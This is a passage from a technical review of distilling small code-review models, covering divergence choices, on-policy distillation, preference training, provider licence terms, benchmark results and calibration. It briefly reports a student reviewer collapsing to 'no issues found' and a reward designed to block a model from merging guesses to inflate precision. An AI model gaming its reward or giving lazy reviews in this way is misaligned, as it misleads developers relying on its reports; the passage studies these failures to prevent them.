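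The order of the two models in the divergence matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Forward KL, KL(q ‖ π), mainly penalises the student for leaving out things the teacher might write, while reverse KL, KL(π ‖ q), penalises it for writing things the teacher would not. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks and a student that can produce only one. Forward KL stretches the student's peak over both, including the middle, where the teacher puts little probability. Reverse KL fits it to one of the two. If a teacher gives high probability to two explanations of a bug, a student trained with forward KL might blend them into one that is wrong, while reverse KL would favour one and lose the other.

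### Why imitation leaves a student unprepared

All the methods so far share a problem if the training text comes from the teacher. The student learns to predict each token after correct text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text, which may contain a mistake. The teacher's reviews don't show how to recover from that mistake, because the teacher didn't make it. For example, a student reviewing the renamed notification might search for the new name instead of the old one and find no other product that uses it. It has never seen a review that starts like this, so it may conclude that the change is safe.

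These errors can compound. Suppose a review takes 100 steps, the student has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each one, and after one mistake every later step goes wrong. The student will average about five bad steps per review, compared with 0.1 if it recovered immediately each time. Song and Zheng, following a 2011 analysis of imitation learning, give the worst case as growing with ε × T², where ε is the error rate and T is the number of steps. Real students recover from some mistakes, so this is an upper limit. But it suggests that compounding is much more serious for a reviewer that searches a repository over many steps than for one that reads a diff and writes two sentences.

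Thinking Machines Lab compares imitation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. A coach who comments on the beginner's own moves would be more useful.

### Having the teacher score the student's own reviews

On-policy distillation provides that coaching. The student writes a review, and the teacher reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself. The score for a token is

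r_t = log q(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the score is −3.0, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.41, and training makes the token more likely. The average of −r_t over the student's own writing is the reverse KL divergence. The teacher has to read the text only once, which takes less compute than writing a review. The student gets a score for every token, whereas in reinforcement learning of the kind used to train SWE-check, the score covers the whole attempt.

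Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of these scores, using a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The teacher penalized most heavily the phrases where the student's reasoning began to go wrong. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, since it followed naturally from what came before. In a code review, the penalty would likewise fall on a mistaken claim such as "nothing else uses this name", not on the verdict "patch is correct". That is the right place for the penalty, but it means a low average penalty doesn't guarantee correct verdicts.

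On-policy distillation can take far less computing than ordinary imitation. Thinking Machines Lab started with an eight-billion-parameter model that had already learned from 400,000 examples and scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The company extended the trend line to estimate that imitation would need about two million examples to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth of the computing imitation would need if the teacher's examples already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to write them.

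The comparison with two million examples is an extrapolation, though, because nobody ran it. The computing figures are also based on a teacher with 32 billion parameters, while the company used one with eight billion, the same as the student. Qwen's developers, who make a Chinese model family, ran both methods. They reached 74.4% on the same problems with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, against 67.6% with 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning. Both results are for mathematics, and a reviewer that has to read a repository before it writes anything would use computing differently.

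In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only what the student writes, so if the student never mentions a certain kind of fault, the teacher has nothing to reward. Song and Zheng explain that a penalty on a bad token moves probability mostly to tokens the student already rated as likely, which may not include the one the teacher would have chosen. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab trains by imitation first, to make the right tokens more likely, and uses on-policy distillation afterwards.

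The teacher may also be a poor guide once the student has gone wrong. Song and Zheng cite work on mathematics in which the teacher became less accurate the more of a student's writing it had to continue from. Some researchers train the teacher to recover from students' errors before it starts scoring. Others test the teacher on each prompt and switch to a different reward where it fails. In those tests, the teacher's confidence was not a reliable sign of when to trust it.

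There is also some disagreement about how far ahead the scores should look. Thinking Machines Lab judges each token only by its own score and found no benefit from including later ones. A method that Song and Zheng describe adds up the later scores with a discount γ between 0 and 1:

A_t = r_t + γ × r_(t+1) + γ² × r_(t+2) + …

An intermediate value of γ worked better than 0, while a value of 1 made training unstable. For a reviewer, looking ahead would also penalize a badly chosen search for the mistakes it leads to. That seems worth testing, but these results come from other tasks.

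The teacher can also be a copy of the student that sees extra information. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained LLM judges this way to choose the better of two answers. One copy of the model saw a person's short explanation of the right choice, and its probabilities guided a second copy that did not see the explanation. The words with which the judge selected its criteria made up 16.7% of the text but 44.4% of the total divergence between the two copies. The training signal was therefore strongest on those words, which ordinary imitation doesn't single out.

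On subjective questions, these judges scored 2 to 9 percentage points higher than judges trained only on whether their final choice was right. The older method remained competitive on objective questions, which Hong and colleagues say include coding. The newer training might therefore help reviewers most in judging severity and relevance, and less in deciding whether a bug exists.

### Correcting a student that finds nothing

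After the imitation stage, Pillai's reviewer answered "no issues found" to everything. Pillai traced this to the training data, which contained what the talk calls "poison templates" and "lazy negatives". Real findings vary and are hard to predict, so if a stock phrase appears often enough in the data, a model could easily reduce its loss by writing that phrase every time.

Pillai's remedy was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of reviews of the same change, one better and one worse. Imitation shows the student only what to write. DPO also shows it what to avoid. If y⁺ is the better review, y⁻ the worse one and π₀ the student before this stage, the standard loss is

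L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. At the start, the expression in square brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.5, the loss falls to 0.22 if the better review becomes four times as likely and the worse one a quarter as likely. The teacher only has to supply text or pick the better of two reviews, so this also works when the teacher is a closed model.

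In Pillai's pairs, a detailed review was preferred to "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). According to the talk's abstract, this ended the collapse, and the student then caught leaked background processes and passwords written to log files. The abstract gives no scores for the repair or for the claim that the student rivals models 5 to 50 times its size. If every pair favours the longer review, the student could start to invent faults in sound changes. Including pairs in which an empty review of a sound change is preferred would guard against that.

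It is also unclear how much of the improvement requires preference training, since the original fault lay in the data. Yu and colleagues tested the two stages separately. They first trained Llama models on the comments that passed their filter, then used the rejected comments as bad examples in KTO, a related method that doesn't need matched pairs. The first stage improved the models significantly and the second only slightly. A team whose student model reports nothing should probably inspect its examples before adding a training stage.

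### Testing the student and training it again

NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models to Optimize Code Review Accuracy* gives an early account of the whole teaching loop, with GPT-4 as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. GPT-4 wrote an exam for the student, graded its proficiency from 1 to 10 and described its weaknesses. GPT-4 then wrote new examples aimed at those weaknesses. The engineers added them to the existing training data, trained the student again and repeated the process until the student stopped improving or the computing budget ran out.

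Given a piece of code and a review of it, the student only had to rate the problem as critical (causing a crash or a security hole), major, minor or trivial (having no noticeable effect). Training improved its accuracy by more than 18% and made it more accurate than Llama 3 70B and NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4. NVIDIA uses such ratings to hide low-severity comments from developers.

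The student also had to explain its ratings, but the evidence that it does this well is weaker. GPT-4 rated the student's explanations as good as or better than the larger models' in every comparison. But GPT-4 had also taught the student, so it may have favored explanations that resembled its own. The exams have a similar weakness. GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the answers, so if it misjudges some kind of fault, the student loses marks for judging that fault correctly, and the next round of training teaches it GPT-4's mistake.

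A team that uses this loop needs a second test set that never feeds into training, with answers confirmed by people or by later fixes. It also has to choose which model to start from in each round. Pillai continues from the previous round's student and says that the improvements compound, but any faults the student has learned carry over too. A team that instead retrains the original small model on all the accumulated examples can at least remove the examples it has found to be faulty.

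### What access and licences allow

Companies that sell access to closed models rarely reveal the models' full probabilities, which rules out matching the distributions exactly. Even a partial list may not be enough for on-policy training. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B Models 40x Faster with TRL* explains that a shortened forward KL uses the teacher's highest-ranked tokens, while a shortened reverse KL uses the student's. If a provider reveals only the teacher's top tokens, some of the student's will be missing. The two models also need the same vocabulary, which models from different families often lack.

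Some benefits of on-policy training require only text from the teacher. The teacher can continue a review that the student has begun, or correct the student's next step, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for Sentinel. Song and Zheng also describe rewarding the student for meeting written criteria that distinguish the teacher's answers from its own.

Licences are a separate obstacle. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers to use its models' output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. It makes an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, if the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. Customers may also use output to tune OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. The current terms are dated January 1, 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a record kept by the independent monitoring service ConductAtlas, so a company should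 check that the version it agreed to still includes the exception.

Anthropic's commercial terms from May 2026, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*, forbid using its services to build a competing product or train competing models without its approval. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows training classifiers, summarisers and anomaly detectors on outputs. It prohibits training models for open-ended text generation and "using Outputs as training targets for models". Taken literally, the quoted phrase covers all distillation, including into the classifiers that the page allows.

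Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids developing models that compete with its services, such as the Gemini API and Google AI Studio. It also forbids trying to extract or replicate the underlying models. A May 2026 summary by ConductAtlas, *Gemini API Terms of Service*, still lists the ban on competing models.

Whether a private reviewer falls under these rules depends largely on what it produces. A student that only labels changes as faulty or sound, or rates severity as NVIDIA's does, is a classifier. OpenAI's exception covers it as long as it stays inside the company, and it resembles the tools that Anthropic allows. A student that writes comments is harder to classify, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell code review and lose business when a student replaces a subscription. A company could still argue that a tool it never sells doesn't compete with anyone, and Anthropic's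 terms don't define a competing product, as ConductAtlas notes. Google's examples are general services for developers, so its rule seems less likely to cover a private reviewer, though the wording is inconclusive.

A customer that breaks OpenAI's restrictions risks having its account closed and, under the May 2025 agreement, also loses its protection against claims for indirect damages, such as lost profits. A company that wants to train a comment-writing student model on a closed model's reviews should first get written permission, an option Anthropic's guidance mentions.

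Alternatively, the company can use a teacher with downloadable weights, as Pillai did with a Qwen model. The company still needs to read the licence, but it can see every probability the teacher assigns and use any of the training methods. Such a teacher is usually weaker than the best closed models.

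## How well do small reviewers find faults in code?

Few published results compare distilled reviewers with their teachers on the same faults, so there is little evidence of how much of a teacher's ability distillation preserves. Most small reviewers with published results were trained on people's comments or known bugs, and others are ordinary small models with no special training. Their results give some idea of what a small model can do.

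### Learning from rewritten human comments

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Analyze Multiple Dimensions of Code Review*, trained a reviewer called MelcotCR from Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. They started with about 12 million GitHub review comments that had led developers to change their code. They removed inactive projects, comments they couldn't match to the original code and comments of little value, which left 12,881, and set aside 1,000 of these for testing. QwQ-32B, a larger open model, rewrote each remaining comment in ten ways so that the small model would learn the finding itself and not one way of phrasing it. Each version quoted the faulty lines, explained the cause, listed the likely consequences and proposed a fix.

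This is only partly distillation, because people found the faults and QwQ-32B wrote the text that the small model was trained to imitate. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, was used only for comparison.

The main measure is the hit rate, the share of test cases in which the model's comment describes the same problem as the human reviewer's. Yu and colleagues measured it on their own held-out cases and on 1,000 cases from the older CodeReviewer dataset. QwQ-32B judged all the answers, and two software engineering students judged a sample. The table also includes Carllm, an earlier reviewer that the team retrained at the same size as MelcotCR. All figures are percentages.

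| Model | Hit rate, held-out | Judged by people | Hit rate, CodeReviewer | Judged by people | Line overlap, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MelcotCR (14B) | 25.4 | 29.7 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 27.2 |
| Carllm (14B) | 21.9 | 25.8 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.7 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 25.2 | 26.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 | 12.2 |

MelcotCR beat DeepSeek-R1 by two cases in 1,000 on the held-out set and lost by about 18 in 1,000 on CodeReviewer, so the two were about equally good. Even the small lead is uncertain, because the researchers reported a hit rate of 24.3% for the full version of their method, not 25.4%, when they tested variations of it. That difference is several times larger than the lead.

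The automatic judge, QwQ-32B, was also biased toward its own answers. It gave them a hit rate of 22.7% on the held-out cases, while people gave them 20.3%. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.53, while the two students' agreement with each other was 0.84. But this bias doesn't explain MelcotCR's result, because people rated MelcotCR higher than QwQ-32B did and put it 3.6 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1.

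MelcotCR's clearest advantage was in marking the right lines. Line overlap is the number of lines that both the model and the human reviewer marked, divided by the number that either marked. If the reviewer marks lines 10 to 12 and the model marks lines 10 to 18, the overlap is 3/9, or 33%. DeepSeek-R1 often marked too much code, which leaves the developer more to read. Carllm did nearly as well as MelcotCR on this measure, so most of the advantage probably comes from training on the lines human reviewers chose rather than from anything specific to MelcotCR.

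The human raters also counted comments that described any genuine problem, even one the original reviewer hadn't mentioned. On the held-out cases, 81.7% of MelcotCR's comments did, compared with 83.6% of DeepSeek-R1's. Nearly one in five of MelcotCR's comments was therefore a false alarm. Every test case contained a problem that a person had pointed out, but most changes a reviewer sees in practice have no faults, so the false alarm rate in use could be much higher.

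MelcotCR received only the change and the surrounding function or class, usually within 1,000 tokens, so the results also don't apply to reviewers that search a repository. More than half of the comments in CodeReviewer failed the filter described in the previous section, so a hit on that dataset may mean the model reproduced a poor comment.

Much of the improvement came from longer reasoning. With ordinary training, the hit rate rose from 20.0% to 22.9% when the prompt made the model summarise the code, trace its main paths and analyse the change. Training on ten wordings added 1.4 points with that prompt but only 0.3 without it.

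### When imitation improves the wrong thing

A model can also get better at imitating human comments without getting better at reviewing. The 2025 C# study, *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review*, tested this, again without distillation, by training models on human comments from public projects and from Lovion, a German software company.

The researchers measured BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a generated comment shares with the human one, and asked six engineers to rate the comments. Training more than doubled the BLEU score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but the engineers found its comments slightly less informative and less relevant than before. The model had originally explained its reasoning at some length, which the human comments it learned from mostly did not do. CodeLlama-7B improved on both BLEU and the engineers' ratings.

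CodeReviewer, a smaller model that shares its name with the dataset, had the highest BLEU score. The researchers think it scored well partly because it learned to use emojis, which were common in the training comments.

On 40 changes from Lovion's own repositories, the small CodeReviewer model was nearly as good as human reviewers at deciding whether a change needed a comment. It did noticeably worse than on the main test set, which the researchers attribute to the variety of Lovion's code. Engineers also rated the human reviewers' comments above those of every model. This part of the study is weak evidence, because only 20 changes needed a comment and the engineers who rated the comments had also written the human ones.

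### Students compared with their teachers

In *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared students with their teachers. The students learned by matching the teachers' probabilities, which is distillation in the strict sense, but all the models were much smaller than a modern code reviewer. The teachers had 126 million and 150 million parameters, and the students had between 0.6 million and 124 million. None of them can write a review. In the task closest to code review, they read a single C or C++ function and decided whether it contained a defect.

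The 126-million-parameter teacher, UniXcoder, was right 65.2% of the time. A student with seven million parameters was right 60.7% of the time when it learned from the correct labels alone and 63.3% when it learned from the teacher. The student also ran nearly eight times as fast as the teacher.

On these figures the student kept 97% of its teacher's accuracy, but that overstates how much it retained, because random guessing would be right half the time. The teacher beat guessing by 15.2 percentage points and the student by 13.3, so the student kept 87% of the teacher's advantage. Wang and colleagues' headline figure, up to 98% of the teacher's performance, has a similar problem because it averages defect detection with two other tasks, and on one of those even the smallest student was right about 95% of the time.

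The student also disagreed with its teacher more often than their small difference in accuracy suggests. They gave the same answer for 73.6% of the functions, and the student was right in 46.3% of the other cases. For every 1,000 functions, replacing the teacher with the student would therefore correct about 122 wrong answers and turn about 142 correct answers into wrong ones. The distillation methods that also match the teacher's internal calculations raised agreement only to about 78%.

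Sentinel, a more modern student, checks other reviewers' comments. Its base model judged 56.8% of the comments correctly, a lower score than it would have got by accepting every comment, and caught only 3 of the 130 bad ones. After learning from the teacher's corrections on 714 training comments, Sentinel caught 49 of the bad comments and rejected only three good ones. GLM-5.3, the best of the other models tested, caught 27 of the bad comments.

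Pan and colleagues didn't report a score for the teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can't tell how much of the teacher's ability Sentinel retained. The teacher had the correct answers when it wrote its corrections, so Sentinel may have learned better judgement than the teacher shows without them. Sentinel's task is also arguably easier than a full review, because the comment already gives the location and the possible fault.

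*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) applies a similar approach to a related task. It uses DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to train two kinds of small model, Phi-3 and Qwen-Coder, to recognise when programs in different languages do the same thing. The researchers tried two methods to get consistent yes-or-no answers from these models, forcing them to state a conclusion and replacing the written answer with a separate classifier. A team training a small model to sort code changes into faulty and sound may need to do the same.

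### SWE-check and the reward behind it

Feng and colleagues tested Cognition's SWE-check both on cases like its training data and on code outside that data, so it is a useful example of how much training on one task can improve a small reviewer. It was trained without a teacher model, so its results can't show what distillation preserves.

The first test of SWE-check used a random selection of tasks built from public repositories and held back from training. Training raised the model's F1 score from 0.09 below that of Claude Opus 4.6 to level with it. The second test used bugs from Cognition's own code, which was kept out of training entirely. There, training narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29, a larger absolute reduction than in the first test, but SWE-check remained far behind Opus. A company whose private code is not in the training set should expect a result closer to the second.

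The F1 scores don't fully reflect what the training aimed for, because the team had switched to F-beta with β = 0.5 to reduce false alarms. But reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt, while F-beta describes performance over many changes. Averaging the F-beta scores of individual changes gives a different number. For example, if a reviewer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 on one change, and the reverse on another, its F1 averages 0.33. But its average precision and recall are both 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.6.

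The team's solution was to approximate F-beta with a weighted sum of precision and recall, which does average correctly. The weights come from the slopes of F-beta, that is, how much it rises when precision or recall rises slightly:

slope for precision = (1 + β²) × R² / (β² × P + R)²

slope for recall = (1 + β²) × β² × P² / (β² × P + R)²

Only the ratio between the weights affects what the model learns. Dividing one slope by the other gives

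precision weight / recall weight = R² / (β² × P²)

Feng's team used the reward P/2 + R, so the ratio was one half. With β = 0.5, this means

R² / (0.25 × P²) = 0.5, so R / P = √0.125 ≈ 0.35

The reward therefore implies that the model's recall was about 35% of its precision when the team calculated the weights. A precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.14 would fit, for example. At those values, one more point of precision adds about 0.43 points to F-beta, and one more point of recall adds about 0.87.

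Although the team was worried about false alarms, it gave recall twice the weight of precision because recall was so low. If recall had equalled precision, the same formula would have given precision four times the weight of recall. The right weights therefore change as the model improves. If recall had risen to half of precision, the formula would have weighted the two equally, but the fixed reward would still have favoured recall. Feng and colleagues report that the slopes didn't change drastically in their runs, and they suggest recalculating them during training if they do.

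The reward also had rules against gaming. The whole attempt scored zero if any reported bug combined two separate issues, because a model could otherwise have improved its precision by merging several guesses into one report.

### Trading accuracy for speed

SWE-check runs when a programmer presses a key, so it also had to be fast. Applied Compute reports that in an early internal trial of 538 uses, people did something else within 5 seconds of starting a review in 49% of cases and within 20 seconds in 74%. The team turned these figures into a penalty that grew with the estimated length of a review.

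It added the penalty only after most of the training was finished. In earlier attempts that trained for both accuracy and speed from the start, the model learned to give quick, shallow reviews that missed real bugs. Training for accuracy first and speed second worked better. At first the model became faster by writing less and running several searches at once, with almost no loss of accuracy. As it got faster still, its accuracy fell noticeably.

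The team chose a stopping point based on how people used the product, and the final model was about ten times as fast as the frontier alternative. Feng and colleagues don't say how much accuracy was lost by stopping there. A reviewer that runs overnight or before a merge could skip the second phase and keep the accuracy.

### Small models without special training

A student model should outperform the best ready-made small model, and some of those already do well. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models with the same prompt on 150 code changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher on F1 than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.365 against 0.343) and cost less than a third as much. No one had trained either model for this test, so the result isn't an example of distillation.

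Haiku had a higher F1 than Sonnet because it reported more suspected faults. Its recall was higher (0.293 against 0.248), but its precision was lower (0.486 against 0.558). Sonnet did better when the researchers gave critical faults four times the weight of medium ones, with a weighted F1 of 0.543 against 0.485. Sonnet also leads, by 0.45 to 0.43, if we calculate F-beta with β = 0.5, as Cognition does.

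The evidence for Haiku is stronger on a separate benchmark by the company Martian, which has 50 real code changes and 136 review comments selected by people. Haiku found 41.2% of the issues and Sonnet 22.1%, with nearly equal precision. Haiku still has the higher F-score with β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall.

OpenAI's models showed a different pattern in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which tested reviewers on 174 changes from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known defect. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the defects and GPT-5.2 found 33.0%. But GPT-5-mini's share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower, so a developer would have had to read more useless comments to find the same number of defects.

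These results come from a setup in which each model criticises and revises its own review. With a single attempt, GPT-5.2 found more defects than GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini caught up because revision raised its detection rate by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for GPT-5.2. Two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, found fewer defects than either GPT model, with or without revision.

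Pereira and colleagues had three language models score the same comments. The models agreed on which reviewers were better but gave them different absolute scores. The main judge matched the majority of three human experts on 71.7% of a sample, and the experts didn't agree with each other very well either, so a difference as small as 33.7% versus 33.0% means little.

Small models can also reject correct code too often. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared two pairs of models, each pair from the same company, on short programs that were either correct or buggy. The smaller models wrongly rejected 18.6% and 18.4% of the correct programs, while their larger siblings rejected 3.8% and 9.4%. Compared with a direct question, a prompt that asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict raised the false rejection rate by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku but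 only 1.9 points for Claude Opus. This may be a problem for the structured reviews that companies want, which usually ask for all three.

### Planted bugs and real ones

Kumar and colleagues found that models did far worse on real changes than on artificial ones. They planted bugs in 100 short pieces of code, for example by removing a check for missing values, and took another 50 changes from projects such as React and Flask. Haiku had the best F1 on both sets, scoring 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes. The other models' scores fell by similar proportions or more.

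Planted bugs are almost certainly easier to find. A typical planted change was 5 lines long, against 117 for a real one, and contained a single mistake of a familiar kind. But the size of the drop is probably misleading because of how the researchers labelled the real changes. Each was a bug fix, and they treated the code it removed or altered as the location of the fault. Fixes often include tidying and reformatting, so some of the "faults" may have been harmless lines.

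The test may have a more basic problem. A bug fix deletes the faulty code. If the models reviewed the fixes as developers submitted them, a model that reported no fault in the new code was right, but the scoring counted this as a missed bug. The right test would show the model the earlier change that introduced the bug, as Pereira and colleagues do.

The Martian results support this doubt. That benchmark also used real code changes, but people had selected the comments, and Haiku's F1 was 0.364, compared with 0.066 on the other benchmark. The two benchmarks also use different repositories and judges, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reviewer's real performance is probably much closer to 0.364 than to 0.066.

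The same problem affects the paper's claim that the length of a change is the main cause of the drop. Haiku's F1 was at least 0.657 on changes under 50 lines and at most 0.070 on longer ones. But all 100 changes with planted bugs were under 50 lines, and 48 of the 50 with real bugs were longer. Comparing short changes with long ones is therefore almost the same as comparing planted bugs with real ones, so the results can't show whether length or the type of bug caused the drop.

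The paper's figures for combining models also look wrong. Kumar and colleagues kept every finding that either of two models had reported, yet they give a recall of 0.226 for Haiku and Sonnet together and 0.293 for Haiku alone. Adding a second model's findings can't remove the first model's correct ones, so the combined recall should be at least as high. Their advice against combining models shouldn't be relied on until someone explains these numbers.

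### Which faults small reviewers miss

Small reviewers commonly have trouble with faults that span several files. Feng and colleagues describe a case where a new setting changes a program's output from timestamps to fractions. Each file looks correct alone, and the reviewer has to follow the data through three of them to notice the conflict. In trials, SWE-check also reported false bugs that it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition elsewhere in the code. The team gave it better tools for finding definitions and retrained it. Reviewers that can't open other files, such as MelcotCR, can't make such checks.

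Large models have this weakness too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change introduced a bug that people later confirmed, and the reviewers had access to the whole repository. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. Reviewers did worse on bugs that required reasoning about distant code and on large changes that mixed several kinds of edits. This is better evidence than Kumar and colleagues' that long changes are harder to review, because the test used the changes that introduced the bugs.

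A model with access to the repository may not use it well. Even large models differ a lot in how long they search. Half of Opus 5's reviews ended within 35 steps, and half of GPT-5.6 Sol's ended within 17. Prompts that encouraged more exploration improved results by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more, while using several agents improved them by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. It therefore makes sense to try a better prompt on the student before paying for a second model.

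Small reviewers also miss performance faults, which make a program slow without making its output wrong. In Kumar and colleagues' test, four of the five models found none of them, and the fifth found 4.5%. One type of planted fault ran a separate database query for every item in a list when a single query would do. This is serious only when the list is long, and the diff usually doesn't show how long it will be. The test had only 16 performance cases, but Yang and colleagues also found that bugs unrelated to a program's basic function were harder to detect. Kumar and colleagues recommend conventional analysis tools for these faults, since such tools can search for known patterns like a query inside a loop.

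Security faults were much easier to find. In Kumar and colleagues' test, all five models caught about 70% of them, probably because mistakes such as unsafe database queries follow well-known patterns. This suggests that a company could use a small reviewer for routine security checks before relying on it to find logic errors, of which Haiku found only 24.5%. However, most of the security cases were probably planted, and real vulnerabilities may be less obvious.

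Pereira and colleagues' results on serious defects are fairly encouraging. GPT-5-mini found 48.8% of the high-severity defects and 26.0% of the medium-severity ones, and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same rates. The two smaller open models, which are more typical starting points for a student, showed no clear difference in how often they missed high- and medium-severity defects.

Unfamiliar code may be the hardest problem for a company to foresee, because public benchmarks don't include its repositories. When Yang and colleagues ran their reviewers on another 800 changes from private repositories at a large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because finding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the project that the diff didn't contain. Sentinel had trouble with large repositories even when it had trained on them. The four models that Pan and colleagues compared by repository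 were right only 59% to 68% of the time on PostHog, the largest, and at least 80% on AutoGPT, one of the smaller ones.

Large models also do worse on unfamiliar code, but SWE-check's results suggest that the drop is larger for specialised reviewers, since the trained model fell behind Opus 4.6 only on Cognition's own code.

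## Can the student tell which cases to pass to the teacher?

A company that distills its reviewer can have the student review every change and pass the ones it is unsure about to the teacher. This works only if the student tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that researchers have hardly tested whether student agents keep their teachers' calibration. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer exam questions or judge text, so it applies to code review only by analogy.

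### Measuring confidence

Suppose a student reports 200 findings and gives each a confidence of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3. Developers then check which ones are real.

| Stated confidence | Findings | Real faults | Share real | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| All | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

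Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here it is (100 × 0.20 + 60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.14. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a real fault and 0 for a false alarm. A false alarm with confidence 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, while a real fault with the same confidence adds 0.01. Lower is better on both measures.

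ECE alone can make useless confidence scores look good. If the student gave all 200 findings a confidence of 0.55, its ECE would be zero, but developers couldn't tell from the scores which findings to doubt. Its Brier score would be 0.25, slightly worse than before.

A third measure, AUROC, depends only on how the student's confidence ranks the cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The student in the table scores 0.68. A student that always states a confidence of 0.55 scores 0.5, the same as ranking the cases at random.

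Suppose the team rescales the student's confidence, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7, 0.6 becomes 0.5 and 0.3 becomes 0.25. The ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.22, but the AUROC is still 0.68. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that the AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher. A company that escalates the least confident fifth of its cases would escalate the same ones before and after the rescaling.

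### How training labels can erase doubt

Take 100 changes that look alike, each of which the teacher considers 70% likely to be faulty. If the team samples one label per change from the teacher, about 70 will be "faulty" and 30 "sound". A student that gives "faulty" the probability p then has an average loss of

−0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, so the student learns the teacher's doubt. If the team keeps only the teacher's top answer, all 100 labels are "faulty". The loss becomes −log p, which is lowest at p = 1, and the student learns to be certain.

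Majority voting has a similar effect. If the teacher labels each change five times and the team keeps the majority answer, about 84% of the labels will be "faulty". With 25 votes, the share rises to 98%. Adding votes makes each label more reliable, but the labels then show less about how close the vote was.

Filtering out disagreements does this too. If the team labels each of these 100 doubtful changes twice and keeps only those whose labels agree, about 49 "faulty" and 9 "sound" examples remain, and the student learns to be 84% confident that such changes are faulty. Datadog's filter, which kept only investigations that matched its existing agent, could have had this effect. Filtering by agreement also removes 42 of the 100 doubtful changes, but only about 10 of every 100 about which the teacher is 95% sure, so the student trains on easier cases than it will meet in use. A team can avoid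 this and still use voting or filtering to choose the text of the review, if it records the original split of votes as the label for the confidence.

Training on the teacher's top answers does less harm when only the student is uncertain. Suppose the teacher can open other files and is rightly certain that 70 of the 100 changes are faulty and 30 are sound. A student that sees only the diffs can't tell them apart, so it learns from the labels to give each change a 70% chance of being faulty, which is correct given what it sees.

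Training on the teacher's full probabilities avoids the problem with training only on its top answers, but the student may still not copy the teacher's confidence exactly. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students trained on full probabilities matched the teacher's confidence when they were confident themselves. When they were less confident, they understated the teacher's confidence, and did so more as the teacher got larger.

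The teacher's probabilities may also be wrong. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher that was 74.5% confident on average in its answers to multiple-choice questions but only 44.7% accurate. A very small student trained on its probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activity, to answer the same questions. The probe was 52% confident and 50.3% accurate. A student trained on the probe's probabilities was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 points instead of 21. These averages don't show whether either student was less confident in the answers it got wrong.

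### How much calibration students have kept

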